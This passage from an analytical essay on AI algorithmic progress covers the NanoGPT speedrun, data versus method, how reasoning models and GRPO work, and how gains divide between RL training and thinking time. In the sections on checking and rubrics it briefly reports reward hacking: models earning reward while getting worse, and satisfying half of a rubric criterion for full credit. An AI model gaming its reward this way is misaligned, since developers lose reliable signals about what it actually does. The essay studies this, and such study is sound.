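| Group of records | Speedup | Share in logarithms | Speedup ÷ 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *By depth:* shallow and moderate | 21× | 89% | 68% |
| deep and breakthrough | about 1.5× | 11% | 5% |
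| *By origin:* imported | 6.7× | 55% | 22% |
| adapted | 3.0× | 32% | 10% |
| invented in the speedrun | 1.6× | 14% | 5% |

The plain fractions in the last column don't add up to 100%. They leave 27% of the speedup unexplained when changes are grouped by depth, and almost two-thirds when they are grouped by origin. Counting the minutes saved is no better, because it favours earlier changes. A change that doubles the speed saves 22.5 minutes at the start of the contest but 1.43 minutes at the end. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was down to 3 minutes by January 2025. By then, contestants had made 96% of the contest's total saving in minutes, but only 79% of its total speedup on a logarithmic scale.

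The 89% is weak evidence that research mattered little, because much of the research happened outside the contest. One record came from adopting FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for computing attention efficiently, and made training 30% faster. METR points out that the tool is sophisticated but was simple to adopt. METR's grades measure how hard it was to bring an idea into the contest, not the earlier work of discovering it. Once contestants had caught up with published research, they invented more. A third of the records after the first 20 contained an original idea, compared with one of the first 20.

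### Muon, and what carries over to large models

The one early invention was an optimiser called Muon. A model's parameters are stored in large matrices, and a few directions tend to dominate the usual optimiser's update to each matrix. Muon orthogonalises the update, which makes its directions about equally strong, so the model also learns in directions that would otherwise contribute little. Exact orthogonalisation would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications.

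Muon made a modest difference in the contest, at most about 1.5×, which was the gain from all the deep and breakthrough ideas combined. But the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted it, so a contest between very small models produced something useful at the frontier. Even a deep idea like Muon is an optimisation rather than a new paradigm by the definition used here, because a model trained with it learns the same task from the same text.

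Other speedrun ideas may not carry over to larger models. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach compared the main contest with a second track for models of about 350 million parameters and found similar gains, slightly larger in the smaller models. The transformer became more valuable with scale, but none of these changes clearly did. Some may work only at one model size, like a carefully tuned learning rate. A colleague of Gundlach's calls such changes scale-specific. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has also said that some of the speedrun ideas are unlikely to scale.

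METR adds that the records include only the ideas that worked, so nobody can tell how many failed attempts each one took. Contamination is also a problem for the four records credited partly to AI agents, because the training data of the agents' models may already have included the relevant ideas.

### Two records that changed the shares

METR's count ended at 86 seconds. By October 2026 the record had fallen to 6.7 seconds, a further speedup of almost 13×. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every step since January 2025, and most of them cut the time by less than 2%. Small steps like these and a few larger ones brought the record from 86 seconds to 67.6. A single submission that bundled many changes then cut it to 39.9 seconds, and Brunborg's submission cut it to 6.7. On a log scale, this last step accounts for 70% of the gain since METR's count.

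It gives the model hints from a lookup table. While the graphics chips train the model, the computer's ordinary processors, previously almost idle, build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This helps with text that recurs too rarely for a small model to memorise. On passages that appear only a few times in the table's source text, such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, the loss was between 3.4 and 4.6 without hints and below 0.2 with them. Most of the overall gain came from more ordinary repetition, such as stock phrases and advertisements.

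The speedup since 2024 is now about 400×. The hints alone produced a sixfold gain, which is 30% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If they count as a deep idea, the share of shallow and moderate changes falls from 89% to at most 64%. This one idea produced its gain within seven months of March, when an analyst looking at the contest would have seen a long run of tiny improvements and might well have expected more of the same.

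Its value for large models is uncertain because they memorise far more text during training, and people mostly want them for tasks other than reciting advertisements.

### The argument that data did most of the work

The speedrun compares methods on one collection of text, so it reveals little about the effect of better data. Forecasters usually call all gains not explained by more compute "algorithmic progress". In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that they should count data separately, and that better data accounts for most of these gains.

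Millidge's main example compares two open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which other models had generated for this purpose. Millidge compares this to examining two equally talented children, one of whom has prepared for the exam since birth. However, Qwen3's dataset is also bigger, so part of its advantage comes from scale.

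Millidge also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as he could tell. The money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. It also pays for RL environments, which are practice copies of websites or computer systems where a model can attempt tasks. Millidge sees this as a reason to expect AGI later, since a system that learned as people do would not need experts to cover every skill by hand.

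Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, can make the contribution of data look especially large. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability and needed 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability, so an analyst who counts only the small model's compute will record a large efficiency gain even if the best models have not improved.

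Millidge says he is drawing on experience and presents no detailed evidence. He proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute to see where the gains come from.

### Testing the argument

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a team publishing on Dwarkesh Patel's website compared the gains from newer data and newer model recipes. They took one public recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on any one collection would have favoured models trained on similar text. At the largest compute budget, the newest data gave an efficiency gain of 12.0× and the newest recipe gave 3.7×.

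The team describes this as 3.24 times more gain from data, but that number is the 12.0× gain from data divided by the 3.7× gain from the recipe. In logarithms, data contributed 1.9 times as much as the recipe. The two gains also overlap. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44×. Data therefore accounts for more of the combined gain in either order, with a share (also in logarithms) of 92% if the data changes first and 52% if the recipe does. The team considers the two mostly independent because separate effects for data and recipe explain 88% of the variation in test scores, but that figure describes scores, not the compute saved.

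This supports part of Millidge's case. The collections differ mainly in how people gathered and filtered web text, and the team did not test synthetic data, distillation or expert-written material. Filtering may also matter less at the frontier, and the recipes may matter more. Large models have the capacity to absorb mediocre text, and aggressive filtering would leave too little to train them on. The team thinks that many improvements in model design helped mainly by letting developers train large models without the run failing or the chips running out of memory.

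Gundlach is more sceptical of Millidge's view. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense benchmark with less than a third of the training tokens, using a newer collection of educational web pages. Some of the saving came from using more varied text, since OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, and some came from a better balance between model size and data. Gundlach suspects that better quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, gave a 2× to 4× gain. He finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics, where developers can prepare data that closely matches the questions.

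Epoch AI estimated how much more compute an older kind of model would have needed to match a newer one's score. From GPT-3 (2020) to gpt-oss-20b (2025), it found a gain in compute efficiency of 2× to 5× a year, or between 32× and about 3,000× over five years. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for Chinchilla and the smaller design changes, including mixture-of-experts, multiply to about 10×, which leaves a factor of roughly 3 to 300 unexplained.

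Better data could account for much of that remainder, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for each token, while gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion, so the newer model could train on almost 50 times as much text with the same compute. gpt-oss-20b is also a reasoning model, and some of its score comes from compute used while answering. The comparison shows a large gain at equal training compute, but it doesn't show that better data caused the gain.

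Ho favours better data over scale-dependent methods as the explanation for the most recent progress, because capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. However, he isn't convinced that data accounts for the full gains, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

### Dividing one gain among several sources

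Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, separates five sources of progress: improvements to the learning algorithm, methods that make long documents practical, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and changes, such as RL on reasoning, that add abilities and are hard to express as efficiency. He thinks improvements to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla, have given a gain of perhaps 10× since 2018.

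He checked this against nanochat, Karpathy's small open project for training a chatbot. Karpathy, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, calculated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and that nanochat beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun. Byrnes divides the 600-fold saving as follows:

| Source | Factor | Share in logarithms |
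|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Optimisations | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Excluding hardware, data accounts for 45% of the remaining 100× in Byrnes's breakdown. But he chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, and he says he has no experience training language models. Several other combinations would fit equally well.

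Byrnes also describes how the same gain can be counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, delays from connecting them lower the figure to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers may report a 1.5× improvement. But an outside analyst who estimates training compute from the number of chips and a typical 60% utilisation has already counted that improvement as more compute. He suspects that this explains part of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better methods and engineering contributed about 4× a year.

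### Telling an optimisation from a new method

One practical way to tell an optimisation from a new method is to check whether the gain has a fixed limit. Chips cannot exceed 100% utilisation, and a number cannot take up less than one bit. Byrnes thinks such engineering might make a hasty first version 20 times faster, but a version that people have already worked on for months perhaps 3 times faster. A new method can raise the limit, as mixture-of-experts did.

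Analysts can also check whether a change reduced the number of operations or only performed them faster. Gundlach had AI models estimate the training compute behind each speedrun record and found that faster execution contributed only about 1.1× between 2024 and 2026. That looks low because three PyTorch upgrades alone sped up training by about 1.13×, though other changes may have used the chips less efficiently and offset some of this gain. The check is more useful for identifying engineering than new paradigms, since Muon and many small adjustments also reduce the operations needed.

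Repeating the comparison at several budgets to see whether the gain grows is the most informative check, but also the most expensive, and at small scale it would have missed Chinchilla. Nobody has published such a comparison for Brunborg's hints at frontier budgets. The hints began as a way to save seconds in a contest, but they also let a model draw on text it never trained on, using previously idle processors. If this keeps helping as models grow, the hints are a new paradigm because they provide a new way to use computation and data, but if large models gain little, they are an optimisation for small ones.

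The contributions of data and method are hardest to separate in reinforcement learning (RL). Millidge calls the move to RL on problems with checkable answers the main true algorithmic advance of recent years, but he also credits data with making it possible. RL has nothing to reward if a model never solves a problem, so the new method began to work only after better training data had produced base models that sometimes reached the right answer.

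## How reasoning models work and how new they were

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. In the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company credited large-scale RL but did not describe the method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its full training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which described two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through RL alone, and R1 had further training to make it pleasant to use. OpenAI has never confirmed how closely its method resembles DeepSeek's, so although R1-Zero shows how a reasoning model can work, o1 may differ in the details.

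### Learning from checked answers

DeepSeek started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and gathered problems whose answers a program can check, such as contest mathematics, programming tasks, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. Each training step then had four parts:

1. The model received 32 problems and wrote 16 separate attempts at each, with an instruction to set out its reasoning before the answer.
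2. A program scored every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against tests. The attempt also earned a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.
3. The training procedure compared each attempt with the others at the same problem. It subtracted the group's average reward and divided by the group's standard deviation, which gives the attempt's "advantage".
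4. It adjusted the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and the tokens in the others less probable. It limited how far one update could move the model, and a penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from a recent copy of itself.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. Leaving out the reward for layout, the rewards are two ones and six zeros:

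mean = 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25

standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433

advantage of a correct attempt = (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73

advantage of a wrong attempt = (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Every token in a correct attempt gets the same +1.73, including any wrong turn that the model later corrected. The advantages depend on how hard the problem is for the model at that moment:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
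|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, it has about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. That chance falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to under 2% at 0.1%.

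DeepSeek calls this procedure group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, an older and widely used procedure, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need that network. When Guo and colleagues tuned PPO carefully, it nearly matched GRPO on a mathematics test, so GRPO on its own is an optimisation.

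### What happened to R1-Zero

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a demanding mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Other abilities changed much less, and one got worse:

| Test | Base model | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 15.6% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 64.4% | 68.9% | 84.0% |
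| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 20.1% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| Following instructions about format (IF-Eval) | 58.6% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

Memorising test problems alone is unlikely to explain the AIME gain. R1 solved 75% and o1 solved 80% of the problems in the 2025 contest, which appeared after the models were trained.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and ran RL again. It then trained on about 800,000 selected answers and finished with a round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the order mattered because the less reliable rewards for helpfulness became usable only once the earlier stages had made the reasoning robust.

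R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, reaching thousands of tokens, although the model was not rewarded for length. Guo and colleagues attribute the longer answers solely to the model's own adaptation. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait", which often marks the point where the model reconsiders, was rare at first but became common after about step 8,000.

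Two facts in their paper qualify this. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and scores and answer lengths both jumped. The base model's training data also included plenty of worked mathematics, some of it on web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so the model didn't have to learn self-correction from scratch. As a partial control, the team applied RL to a small Alibaba mathematics model that predates o1 and so couldn't have learned from the output of reasoning models. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version.

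The final RL run for R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, worth about $202,000 at rental prices. That is less than 4% of the GPU-hours in DeepSeek-V3's final training run, though the R1-Zero figure excludes failed experiments. More compute alone is a poor explanation for so large a gain at so little extra cost. But the gain was cheap only because DeepSeek had already paid to train the base model.

### Where the parts came from

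Guo and colleagues trace several lines of earlier work, including chain-of-thought prompting, which Google researchers introduced in 2022. A few examples in the prompt show the model how to write out intermediate steps. Others soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" was often enough on its own. Such prompts improved answers without further training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes o1 as the full realisation of the idea, because OpenAI applied it during training as well as when the model answers.

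Training a model on its own correct solutions also dates from 2022. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and researchers then train it on the attempts that reached the right answer. In the example with eight attempts, STaR would train the model only on the two correct ones, while GRPO would also make the six wrong ones less likely.

Other researchers wanted a more detailed signal than one score per attempt, so they built step-by-step reward models, which score each line of a solution. Hunter Lightman, later a member of OpenAI's o1 team, was lead author of one of the best-known papers on these models.

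RL had its most famous successes in games, especially with AlphaGo. Noam Brown, who worked on poker programs before joining the o1 team, points out that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top players if it had to move instantly. Researchers therefore knew that extra thinking time could help a great deal, but AlphaGo's search method did not work for poker.

On the day of the release, Jason Rute recognised the combination from a neighbouring field, machine learning for theorem proving. In a thread that van Doorn (2024) had opened on a forum for that field, titled *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, he called the approach "very reminiscent" of systems that write computer-checked proofs, which already combined search with self-improvement through RL.

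The parts already existed, but it was not obvious which ones to use. DeepSeek tried step-by-step reward models and abandoned them, because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, hard to judge whether a step is right, and easy for the model under training to exploit the reward model. It also tried the kind of search that AlphaGo used, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and the team could not train a good enough network to guide the search. Guo and colleagues caution that these failures do not prove either approach is hopeless.

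### How OpenAI arrived at o1

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave a similar account after the launch, in Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*. He said that o1 followed years of research, much of which "didn't actually pan out". OpenAI's leaders were convinced that something in this direction had to work and kept funding it through the setbacks.

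Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and his group had built several specialised systems. After a number of fixes, a model trained with the new method scored higher than all of them. When the team read its reasoning, they saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong, and go back to try another approach. Lightman had doubted that a program built to predict the next token would ever do this.

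Brown and his colleagues had discussed at length how to build in such backtracking. Eventually they decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and the behaviour appeared without special design. So both companies got their best results from a simpler method than the ones they had tried to engineer, as Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* would predict. But the interview is a retrospective account by the people who succeeded, with no technical detail, and it can't show how many equally confident teams failed.

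Lightman also said that academics who join OpenAI may be surprised by how much of the work is engineering. Running new algorithms on new systems at unprecedented scale is hard, and Brown expected that getting models to think for longer would be hard too. The idea was simple, but so was the idea of making GPT-2 larger, and getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 still took years.

### How quickly others followed

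Alibaba released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ in November 2024, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. On the 2024 AIME, o1-preview had scored 44.6%, against 9.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. QwQ's preview scored 50.0%. R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as the 79.2% of the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024.

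In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, says the company worked on reasoning for years, but the approach spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in "just a few months". Copying is only part of the explanation. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, so rivals could not simply train on it. The text DeepSeek used for its base model ended in July 2024, before o1's release. DeepSeek researchers had also published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, earlier that year, so at least one rival was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics. The others learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, which may have been the most useful thing it revealed.

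### Whether it was a new paradigm

Reasoning models seem to qualify as a new paradigm because they introduced two new ways to improve performance with more compute. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with more compute for RL and with more compute for each answer. It also said that the limits on this kind of scaling differ substantially from those on pretraining. Brown thought the new scaling mattered more than anything o1-preview could do at the time, because people were worried about the cost of pretraining and the supply of text.

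Developers quickly extended how long models think. At the launch, Brown wrote that o1 thinks for seconds but that OpenAI wanted later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks (*o1*, 2024). Within about a year, thinking time on mathematics had risen from a tenth of a minute to around 100 minutes, a thousandfold increase, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

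Developers could already spend compute in both places. Companies had used RL since 2022 to make chatbots more helpful, and researchers could spend more compute on an answer by sampling many and taking a vote. Reasoning models increased the amount of compute that developers could usefully spend. In R1's RL training, for example, DeepSeek used its reward model for helpfulness only in the last 400 steps, because more steps risked teaching R1 to exploit it. With automatically checked answers, R1-Zero kept improving over 10,400 steps, so DeepSeek could usefully train it for much longer. How much of the gains came from the training and how much from the longer answers is a separate question.

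The objection that reasoning models combine older techniques is weaker, because the definition depends on what a method does with compute, not on where its ideas came from. The transformer also combined existing components.

A more convincing argument is that reasoning models need a strong base model. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on general models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed, as answers grew longer and became repetitive without getting more accurate. RL began to produce substantial gains on models of 32 billion parameters and above. Even at 32 billion, a model trained to imitate R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47.0% for one trained with RL. Size isn't the only requirement, since the Alibaba model that improved had just 7 billion parameters but specialised in mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told *Nature* in 2025 that reasoning models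 do not learn to think "in a vacuum" but build on what pretraining has taught them, as The Decoder reported.

This dependence does not disqualify reasoning models as a new paradigm, but it makes credit for their gains harder to assign, as scale did for the transformer. RL on checked answers would have achieved little with the base models of 2020, and the base models of 2024 scored poorly on contest mathematics without it. The dependence may also explain why several companies succeeded within months of one another, if their base models had all become strong enough at about the same time. In that case, progress in pretraining strongly influenced when the new method arrived, although researchers still had to find it.

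Fast replication is weak evidence about whether a method was new. It matters more for forecasting, because it means the company that discovers a new method may lead by months rather than years.

### Why checking matters so much

Brown says the method works well on problems whose solutions are harder to produce than to recognise. A Sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check, so extra thinking helps. Somebody who does not know the capital of Bhutan gains nothing from thinking longer, and would not recognise the right answer either. Many problems in mathematics, science and programming are like Sudoku in this respect. OpenAI's early results fit this pattern, with human evaluators strongly preferring o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

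In *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Pachocki explains that mathematics also appealed to OpenAI because its problems can be almost arbitrarily hard while success stays easy to measure, which made it the company's "north star" for reasoning models.

Without a reliable way to check a model's answers, training can raise its reward while making the model worse. In one DeepSeek experiment, the reward for helpfulness kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn reward without doing what its developers wanted. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because it could not easily determine whether they were correct.

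The check must be fast as well as reliable. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, but R1 has a rating of 2,029 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, compared with 1,134 for V3. On a test of repairing real software, R1 scored only 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for V3. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the long time each software evaluation takes, which had kept them from using much RL on such tasks.

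### Extending RL to work that is hard to check

Proofs were an early test of whether the method could be extended. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. Alexander Wei of OpenAI told Scientific American that he had been thinking about proofs for some time, and that after seeing rapid progress his team decided on a "mad dash" for the contest. The team attributes the result to general techniques for longer thinking and for tasks that are hard to verify, but has not published them in detail.

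Professional work is harder to mark than a proof. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) reported that the model matched or beat experts in roughly half of cases on tasks from more than 40 occupations. This is a useful baseline for judging later progress, though it measures the whole model rather than the effect of RL.

By 2026 OpenAI was applying RL to such work directly. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team there, said in an interview about GPT-5.5 (*OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, The Transcript Desk) that the company had taken tools built for problems with checkable answers and adapted them to users' needs. He thinks the models became reliable enough around December 2025 to do a significant part of OpenAI's own work. His interviewer cited GPT-5.5 scores of 88.5% on OpenAI's internal investment-banking modelling tasks and 51.1% on a test of office work. Dubois also credits better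 pretraining and engineering, so the scores do not measure RL's contribution alone.

The main published technique replaces the single right answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that another model applies. In an invented medical example, an answer might earn one point for naming the likely cause, one for advising urgent care and one for avoiding a dangerous drug. An attempt that earns two of the three points gets a reward of 0.67, and the rest of the update works as before. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checked answers with rubrics worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can also help in mathematics, by penalising faulty steps that happen to lead to the right answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries to exploit the gap between producing and recognising good work in fields where no program can verify the result.

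But the grader is still a model, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with one grader, then had three frontier models from different families judge the results. With a weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, but the independent judges did not see the same improvement. The models had learned, for example, to get full credit for a two-part criterion by satisfying only half of it. Stronger graders greatly reduced this problem but did not remove it. Even with strong graders, answers that met more of the criteria were sometimes worse overall in the opinion of judges who did not use the rubric, because a rubric can leave out much of what makes an answer good.

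Progress also depends on people who know each field. Dubois finds that the algorithm transfers well from one field to another, but that a model's skills transfer only between tasks that demand the same abilities. A model that is good at mathematics contests will probably be good at programming contests, where the question also contains everything it needs. But practising for contests does not teach it to handle a vague client request or find out what information is missing. OpenAI therefore has to choose which fields to work on, collect data for each and find experts who can recognise good work. Most of this is optimisation within the paradigm that o1 opened, and it is slower than adding chips.

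Pachocki reports encouraging signs in these broader fields and expects large improvements. He thinks that hard-to-judge tasks and very long tasks pose much the same difficulty. Even if a year-long mathematics project has a clear goal, it isn't clear what to do on the first day, so a model has to learn to judge partial progress. DeepSeek tried to solve a small version of this problem with step-by-step reward models, which failed on single mathematics questions.

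## Dividing the gains of reasoning models between training and thinking time

A reasoning model outscores the model its developers started from partly because RL has improved it and partly because it writes much longer answers. The developers pay for the training once, but for the longer answers every time somebody uses the model. Further progress therefore adds little to the cost of each use if training produced most of the gain, but makes the model more expensive to run if longer answers did.

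### Comparing answers of equal length

To separate the gains from training and thinking time, an analyst needs a reasoning model that can run with different amounts of thinking, and the model its developers started from. The analyst plots the scores of the starting model and of the reasoning model at each thinking setting against average answer length in tokens, with length on a logarithmic scale, and fits a line through the reasoning model's points. The line shows what the reasoning model would score if its answers were as short as the starting model's. The gain from training is the difference between that score and the starting model's actual score, and the gain from thinking time is the further increase from there to the score at the longest answers.

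Toby Ord of the University of Oxford applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He assumed that Anthropic had built this reasoning model from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users nicknamed Sonnet 3.6.

One of his tests was MATH level 5, a set of hard problems from high-school competitions. At Sonnet 3.6's answer length, the line for Sonnet 3.7 passes 6 percentage points above Sonnet 3.6's score. Answers up to 30 times as long add another 28 points:

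total gain = 6 + 28 = 34 points

share from longer answers = 28 ÷ 34 = 82%

A 30-fold increase is about 1.5 tenfold increases, so the line rises by roughly 19 points each time answers become ten times longer. Each gain of that size requires ten times as many tokens as the one before, although the gains look steady on the chart.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
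|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (a practice version of the contest) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The 92% is probably too high, because test scores cannot follow a straight line all the way to 0% or 100%. When Ord fitted S-shaped curves instead, the gain from training was still much smaller than the gain from longer thinking. If his assumption about the starting model is wrong and Anthropic also improved Sonnet 3.7 in other ways, RL would account for even less of the gain at equal length. A larger weakness is that he compared only one pair of models, from one company, on three tests with short, checkable answers.

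### Why an earlier analysis found an even split

Ord reanalysed data that Anson Ho and Arden Berg had published two months earlier in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. To express the gain in pretraining compute, they fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, and divided that by the compute used to train GPT-4o. The result was about 9× on GPQA Diamond. Estimates across several tests and pairs of models ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×, although the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute.

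Ho and Berg thought this gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. It is larger than the lowest estimates of the transformer's gain, such as 7×, but smaller than the several-hundred-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for 2023 budgets.

Ho and Berg split the gain between training and thinking by looking at Sonnet 3.7 with its extended thinking switched off. In that mode, it kept about half the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the whole gain is 10×, training and thinking contribute about 3.2× each.

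But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote answers two to three times as long as its predecessor's. Ho and Berg noted that this makes their estimate uncertain, while Ord's method counts the extra length as thinking time. On his line for MATH level 5, doubling the length of an answer adds about 6 points. A model on that line with answers twice as long as Sonnet 3.6's would score about 12 points higher than Sonnet 3.6, with about 6 of those points coming from the extra length. Training accounts for 35% of the total gain if it is credited with all 12 points, and 18% if it is credited only with the 6 that remain at equal length. Some of the remaining disagreement arises because one analysis compares amounts of compute and the other compares test scores.

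Neither split shows what would have happened without RL. Ord's charts have no data point for Sonnet 3.6 writing answers 30 times as long, and he says that RL taught the model to use such long answers productively. The 28-point gain therefore came from training and thinking time together, much as most of the transformer's value came from combining a new design with larger budgets. Ord's 82% is the share of the gain that has to be paid for again with every question, so it is useful for forecasting costs but is poor evidence that the new method mattered little.

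The same kind of chart can expose the common mistake of comparing two models given different amounts of thinking time. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles about three months after o1 had reached 32%. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord pointed out that o3's highest setting had used more than 1,000 times as much compute per puzzle as o1's lowest. At that setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this test and never showed the two models at the same cost, so nobody could tell from the public results how much of the improvement came from a better model.

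### How much more RL compute buys

Once a company has a reasoning model, it can train the next one with more RL. Ord estimated the returns in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), mainly from OpenAI's two charts of o1's AIME score, one against RL compute and the other against compute per answer. Increasing compute per answer about 100-fold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

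A tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking compute. An improvement that takes 100× more thinking compute therefore takes about 10,000× more RL compute, and 10× more RL compute gives about the same improvement as 3× more thinking compute.

The 10,000× figure is rounded. A rise of 33 points for every factor of 100 implies about 4,300× for a 60-point rise. A later OpenAI chart covering the training of both o1 and o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000, which implies about 7,400× for the same 60-point rise. Ord also found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, as he would expect if o3 had ten times the RL compute. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but that confirms little, because he inferred GPT-5's RL compute from the pattern he was testing.

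These poor returns were still a bargain at first, because RL used so little compute compared with pretraining. The table starts with RL at 1% of pretraining compute. Each row is worth about as much as tripling the length of the answers:

| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
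| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

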